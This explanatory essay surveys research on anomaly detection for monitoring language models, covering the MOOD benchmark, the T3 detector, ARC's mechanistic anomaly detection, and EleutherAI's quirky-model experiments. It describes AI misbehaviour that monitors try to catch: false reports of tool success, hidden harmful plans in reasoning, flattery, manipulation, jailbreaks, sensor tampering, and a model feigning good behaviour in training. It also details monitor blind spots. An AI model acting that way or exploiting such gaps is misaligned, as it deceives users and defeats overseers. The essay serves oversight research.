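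An input's origin still matters for deciding what to do. A blurred photograph from a working camera and one from a camera with a cracked lens may cause the same error, but only the cracked lens needs repair. Some errors are also much more serious than others, so a monitor that catches many trivial errors but misses a few dangerous ones can score well on a simple error count.

Judging by errors also requires correct labels, including for inputs the monitor did not flag. An expert who labelled 1,000 random inputs from this stream would find about 21 errors, enough for a rough estimate of the overall error rate, but only about one foreign input. Measuring how the system handles foreign inputs would therefore require a separate test with foreign inputs chosen for the purpose.

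## Harmless and harmful novelty in language-model monitoring

Operators of language models often run a monitor, a program that reads conversations and flags some for blocking or human review. It is meant to catch harm, such as dangerous instructions or a lie to the user. Rare conversations and out-of-distribution ones can both be harmless, so telling them apart is not enough. The table gives examples for a model whose reference data are ordinary English conversations.

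| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Common | A request for a recipe | Flattery that confirms a user's mistake |
| Rare but normal | A question about medieval Icelandic law | A request for help with a poisoning |
| Out-of-distribution | The recipe request in Swahili | A false report that a failed software command succeeded |

An anomaly score can help tell the rows apart but not the columns. The distribution of normal conversations doesn't show which unusual ones are harmful, so the operator needs other evidence, such as labelled examples, a written policy or a person's judgement. Anomaly scores are still useful because safety classifiers learn from examples of harm already collected, and a harm that nobody foresaw may look unlike any of them.

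### Scores from text and activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One simple score is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it) )

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Perplexity tends to be higher for text unlike the model's training data.

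Other scores first turn the text into a list of numbers. The list can come from an embedding model, which is a network that gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings, or from a language model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes the text. Detectors often use the activations at the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole text. They then apply a familiar score to the list, such as the Mahalanobis distance from a set of harmless conversations.

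Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, use a sparse autoencoder to convert the activations into a much longer list of features before measuring distance. The list typically has about 16,000 features, of which only about 100 are active for any one text. One of their methods clusters harmless examples by their features, then scores a new text by its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster, counting only the features most often active in harmless text.

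They tested this method on six language models, using harmful requests, hateful text and attack prompts as the foreign data. The table shows its AUROC in three situations.

| Model | Familiar harmless text only | New kinds of harmless text included | After calibration with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 | 0.265 | 0.986 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.522 | 0.973 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.937 | 0.712 | 0.978 |
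| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.386 | 0.985 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 | 0.750 | 0.969 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.454 | 0.962 |

The new harmless text came from two collections missing from the reference data, one of everyday sentence completions and one of ordinary requests to an assistant. When the test included this text, the AUROC fell below 0.5 for three of the six models, which means harmful text usually looked more normal than harmless text.

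Chen and colleagues calibrated the method by rescaling the scores within each cluster, using labels for 1% of the harmful text and 1% of the new harmless text. This worked because the two kinds of text tended to fall into different clusters. The labels added information about harm that the distances lacked. A classifier trained on labelled harmful text did about as well in the same test, with an AUROC between 0.953 and 0.981. The labelled and test examples came from the same collections, so the experiment doesn't show how the calibrated method would score other kinds of harmless text.

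### The MOOD benchmark

Existing safety classifiers have been trained on vast collections of known harms, so it is hard to test them on harms that were not in their training data. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own monitors on a deliberately narrow dataset. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), includes 85,164 training conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and seven test sets with kinds of failure absent from the training data.

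The basic monitor is a guard model, a language model that they trained on the labels to estimate the probability that a conversation is unsafe. They then added an anomaly score from perplexity, from the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's activations, or from both:

combined score = guard score + λ × anomaly score

They chose the largest weight λ that did not reduce detection of the known kinds of harm, and set each threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows the share of failures each monitor caught when built from Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model.

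| Kind of failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat safety training) | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about software tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Undisclosed use of software tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure computer code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Reasoning that contains a hidden harmful plan | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
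| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Advice that aims to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

Feng and colleagues report that adding both scores raised average detection from 38.8% to 45.7%. Those averages include a test set of known kinds of harm, where the guard model alone caught 90.8%. On the seven new kinds, average detection rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. The improvement is about the same size with or without the known kinds, but the monitors missed a larger share of the new failures than they did in the published averages.

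No monitor in the table caught more than 9% of the failures involving software tools or insecure code. In the training data, calls to software tools always succeeded and the conversations were labeled "safe", so the guard model probably learned to treat such conversations as harmless. Perplexity helped detect flattery, which affects the wording of a whole answer, but not false claims about tools, which may be one ordinary-looking sentence in a long conversation. An ensemble of five guard models did slightly worse than a single one because their outputs were nearly the same.

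Adding anomaly scores took little compute. A monitor built from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with both scores caught an average of 29.9% of failures across the seven new kinds, compared with 28.5% for a 32-billion-parameter guard model without an anomaly score.

More varied training data also helped, though not reliably. Feng and colleagues trained a guard model on six of the new kinds of failure and tested it on the remaining one. They compared it with a group of six guard models, each trained on one of the six kinds, and counted a failure as caught if any model in the group flagged it. The single model caught 81.6% of hidden harmful plans, compared with 58.4% for the group, but only 61.2% of jailbreaks, compared with 68.6%. The comparison somewhat favours the group, because six models with a false-positive rate of 1% each can together flag up to 6% of familiar safe conversations.

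### What the Swahili repair shows

MOOD also tests harmless novelty, using 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. With perplexity added, the monitor flagged 10.9%, and with the Mahalanobis distance it flagged 98.4%. At that last rate, if 1% of a million harmless conversations a day were in Swahili, they would cause about 9,800 false alarms, nearly as many as all the other conversations together.

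Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference data for the Mahalanobis distance. The share of Swahili conversations flagged fell to 7.6%, and average detection of harm stayed at 44.8%. Since so few examples removed most of the false alarms, the main problem was that the reference data had lacked Swahili conversations, which are rare but normal for an assistant with some Swahili-speaking users.

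A calculation with one measurement shows how 20 examples can have such a large effect. Suppose the measurement has a standard deviation of 1 across 10,000 reference conversations, and Swahili conversations lie 100 standard deviations from the mean. Their squared distance is 10,000. Adding 20 of them to the reference data raises the variance to about 21, so the squared distance falls to about 480. The extreme uranium reading in the NIST example lowered its own score in the same way.

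The larger variance also lowers the anomaly scores of conversations that nobody has reviewed. In this example, the score of a conversation 100 standard deviations out on the opposite side falls by almost the same amount, although that conversation may have nothing to do with Swahili. With thousands of measurements, the effect depends on the directions in which the added examples lie, but the Mahalanobis distance can't restrict it to harmless text.

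Feng and colleagues did not test the effect of adding harmful conversations by mistake. The calculation would be the same, because the covariance matrix contains no information about harm. If 20 harmful conversations had as large an effect as the 20 Swahili ones, the monitor would flag only 76 of the next 1,000 similar harmful conversations instead of 984. Even one mistake can matter, since adding a single conversation in the one-measurement example halves the squared distance of others like it.

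Adding a harmful conversation to the reference data by mistake is also hard to notice, because the only effect is fewer alarms. Missing harmless text, by contrast, causes false alarms that continue until someone investigates. Operators therefore have good reason to review each conversation before adding it to the reference data. Harmful ones belong in the guard model's training data, labelled as unsafe.

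MOOD has no set of harmful conversations in Swahili, so it is unclear how well the repaired monitor would detect them. Once the monitor no longer treats Swahili as unusual, detecting harm in it depends mostly on the guard model, which was trained on English examples. The guard model flagged none of the harmless Swahili, but this doesn't show that it understands the language, since a model that never flagged Swahili would get the same result.

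The repair was also easy because all 500 conversations were new in the same obvious way. Other harmless conversations are new in more varied ways. If an assistant encountered 1,000 new kinds of harmless text and each needed 20 examples, people would have to find and check 20,000 conversations.

### Modelling safe use

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, propose to model only safe use and treat departures from it as potential threats. Their detector, T3, learns from about 40,000 ordinary requests to assistants and needs no harmful examples. It computes three embeddings of each new prompt and takes four measurements from each:

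- precision, which is whether the prompt lies within the neighbourhood of any safe example
- density, which measures how many safe neighbourhoods contain the prompt
- recall, the share of safe examples that lie within the prompt's own neighbourhood
- coverage, which is whether any safe example lies there at all

A safe example's neighbourhood is a ball that reaches its k-th nearest other safe example, while a new prompt's neighbourhood reaches its k-th nearest other new prompt in the batch. T3 uses either a Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine to model how the twelve measurements vary for safe prompts, and flags unusual combinations.

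The paper's main measure is FPR@95, which it defines as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. The table shows some of the results, alongside the lowest FPR@95 from any competing method.

| Harmful text | T3, bell curves | T3, support vector machine | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 2.5% | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 3.7% | 3.5% | 10.7% |
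| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 20.8% | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| AdvBench (attack prompts) | 15.8% | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| JailbreakBench (attack prompts) | 53.6% | 45.4% | 66.9% |
| BeaverTails (harmful requests) | 78.5% | 87.6% | 72.7% |

The figures range from 2% to 21% across all six toxicity sets, and from 16% to 88% across the six sets of attacks and harmful requests. The paper's text overstates T3's lead. It gives the best competing figures on OffensEval and Davidson as 75.2% and 61.7%, but the paper's own results include competitors at 51.7% and 10.7%.

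The published figures also don't seem to match the paper's definition of FPR@95. On OR-Bench, a test with 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones, T3's figure is 22.17%, which is 133 out of 600. No whole number out of 1,500 gives that percentage. On another test, with 250 safe prompts and 46 attacks, the figure is 4.35%, or 2 out of 46. The figures therefore appear to be the share of harmful prompts that pass when the threshold accepts 95% of safe ones. If the same is true of the table, T3 would miss 2% of the offensive posts and up to 88% of the harmful requests while flagging 5% of safe prompts.

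On either reading, the tests measure how well T3 separates harmful text from ordinary requests to an assistant, which is not quite the same as detecting harm. Much of the harmful text came from social media and the safe text did not, so a detector that recognised only the style of social media posts could also do well. Including harmless social media posts would have helped control for this.

The same problem affects the tests in other languages. Ganguly and colleagues report an AUROC of about 0.98 with the support vector machine for harmful prompts in each of 14 languages, but they don't report separately how often T3 flags harmless prompts in those languages. This matters because a detector can react to the language alone, as the harmless Swahili text in MOOD shows.

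OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but for that test T3 learned from 3,500 prompts of the same kind, so they were no longer new to it. The result is therefore weak evidence of how T3 would treat such prompts after learning only from ordinary requests.

T3's results also depend on the other new prompts in the batch, which two of its four measurements, recall and coverage, use. Without these two, FPR@95 rose from less than 2% to 20–35% on four test sets. Batches with many harmful prompts from one source are unlike ordinary traffic, in which a single harmful prompt may arrive among thousands of harmless ones.

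T3 fails when its reference data contain the harm it should detect. In one test, the "safe" and harmful answers came from the same dataset, and even the safe ones included lists of profanities. T3 and every other method performed close to chance. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that T3 depends on well-chosen reference data, so people still have to judge what is harmful before the detector can learn what is typical.

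### Flagging unusual reasons

A harmful event can also produce inputs and outputs that look normal. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Paul Christiano, November 2022) proposes a way to detect such events. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model has represented internally but does not report.

In Christiano's example, a diamond lies in a vault and a model predicts what the vault's cameras will show. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will really stay there. The cameras would show the same picture if a thief replaced it with a perfect fake, so the predicted picture can't settle the question. The proposal rests on four premises:

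- The owner can collect trusted cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really in the vault.
- The model's internal computations contain an explanation of why it predicts a steady image in those cases.
- That explanation fails when the image is steady for another reason, such as a fake diamond.
- Software can find the explanation and check whether it applies to a new case, even if no person understands it.

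If all four hold, the owner can flag any prediction that the usual explanation does not account for. For example, the image of a real diamond stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable object, while the image of a fake stays the same because someone built the fake to look like the original.

The method treats an input as anomalous when the model produces its output in a new way, even if the input and output are ordinary. A strange input that the model handles in the usual way counts as normal, so the method could ignore harmless novelty. For example, a Swahili request for a recipe might pass if the model produced its answer just as it would in English.

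The fourth premise is the furthest from being met. ARC did not yet have a satisfactory definition of an explanation, and Christiano wrote that finding explanations for a real model might be impossible. The third premise is plausible in the diamond example, but that depends heavily on how broadly "the usual reason" is described.

Rare but normal cases cause false alarms here too. ARC allows for a small share ε of tampering in the trusted cases, and any set of reasons that together account for no more than ε of those cases is suspect. Suppose ε is 0.1%, and the diamond stays in the vault in 0.05% of trusted cases because a jammed door stopped a thief. The method can't distinguish this reason from hidden tampering, so it flags every jammed door, even though jammed doors are in-distribution. The owner could avoid these false alarms by lowering ε below 0.05%, but only with good evidence that tampering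 is rarer than that.

### Harmless events with new explanations

New events cause a more serious problem than rare ones. Suppose the trusted cases included no attempted thefts, and an AI system guarding the vault later stops a thief by filling the corridor with foam. The diamond is still there, but the explanation for this now involves a thief, a corridor and foam. Christiano acknowledges that the method might flag such a defence just as it would flag tampering.

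One could describe the usual reason more broadly, as "the diamond never left the vault", which would cover the foam. But broad descriptions can also cover behaviour that the monitor should flag. Suppose a model behaves well during training only because doing so serves some goal of its own, and later causes harm for the same goal. The description "it did what served its goal" would explain both actions. Li and colleagues' example of dog and cat breeds raised a similar difficulty.

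Christiano's reply uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If nobody tries to steal the diamond, or if the foam stops the thief, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is safe, so the two readings share a cause. If someone tampers with the sensors, each gives a normal reading for a separate reason.

ARC's method would therefore flag a new case if it finds an explanation that accounts for nearly all the trusted cases and for each reading in the new case, but not for the agreement between those readings. No such explanation should exist for the foam, because the diamond's safety accounts for both readings and their agreement. One should exist for tampering, because none of the trusted cases involve agreement produced by tampering.

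The reply depends on the same explanations that nobody yet knows how to find, and ARC had mostly set it aside until it could work out the details. Agreement between sensors also doesn't prove that the diamond caused it, because if both sensors send their readings through one faulty recorder, they may agree only because the recorder has frozen.

A guard that is honestly protecting the sensors can look like it is tampering with them, too. If a thief threatens both the camera and the plate, a good guard has to protect both sensors as well as the diamond. One way to apply the two-sensor idea is to predict what would happen without some of the guard's actions and check whether the sensors would disagree. Without the action that protects the camera, they might, so this check could flag a guard that did nothing wrong.

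False alarms matter less if a person can investigate them. Christiano notes that for some uses it may be acceptable to flag every new situation and examine it. False alarms are a greater obstacle when the system has to choose between plans on its own, because it would avoid good plans that work in a new way.

### Experiments with quirky language models

EleutherAI, a research group, has tested simple versions of mechanistic anomaly detection on "quirky" language models. In experiments from 2023, the group trained models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to use an unreliable rule when the prompt named Bob. The rule sometimes gave correct answers, so the answer alone did not show which method the model had used. A simple detector separated the Alice and Bob cases with an average AUROC of 0.95, but it could have done so by detecting the names.

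Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used 16 names for each role. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names. Using more names made detection harder on most tasks, which suggests that the earlier detectors had relied partly on the names.

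The team applied many scores, including the Mahalanobis distance and the Local Outlier Factor, to the models' activations and to estimates of how much each part of the network affected the answer. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the detectors for some of the tasks, with the best result in brackets.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 (1.000) | 0.932 (1.000) |
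| Squaring | 0.962 (0.976) | 0.971 (1.000) |
| Population of a city | 0.909 (0.987) | 0.494 (0.581) |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 (0.760) | 0.528 (0.741) |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 (0.952) | 0.524 (0.583) |

Detection mostly worked on arithmetic and was much less consistent elsewhere. On the hemisphere task, Llama never learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was nothing to detect. It did learn to do so for population and sentiment, but the average detector still performed close to chance on both. The best results also somewhat overstate how well detection would work in practice, because an operator would have to choose a detector before knowing which one works.

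The most direct evidence for Christiano's idea comes from questions on which Alice and Bob give the same answer. With Mistral's activations, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.828 on these questions and 0.790 on those where the answers differed, so the detector was not just responding to wrong answers. It may have responded to a different way of reaching the answer, or to some trace of the Bob-like names in the activations.

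Trying many detectors added less evidence than their number suggests, because some gave similar results. When the Mahalanobis distance and the Local Outlier Factor both used activations, their AUROCs had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, so they mostly did well or poorly on the same tasks and layers. Detectors based on the effects of different parts of the network were less correlated (0.60 in one comparison), but simply combining information from activations and effects did not improve detection.

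These experiments include one kind of harmless novelty, since the hard questions and new names appear in both the Alice and the Bob cases. The AUROC doesn't measure how many of Alice's correct answers to such questions would score above a threshold set on the easy ones. That number could be large, because EleutherAI found that for some tasks the hard questions produced noticeably different activations even when the model answered as Alice.

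In every case the new mechanism was also the unreliable one, so a detector that flagged every new mechanism would have scored perfectly. To test the objection about harmless events with new explanations, researchers could add a third character who answers correctly by an unfamiliar method. Johnston and colleagues did not include one, so we cannot tell from their results whether a detector would distinguish new methods that work from those that don't.
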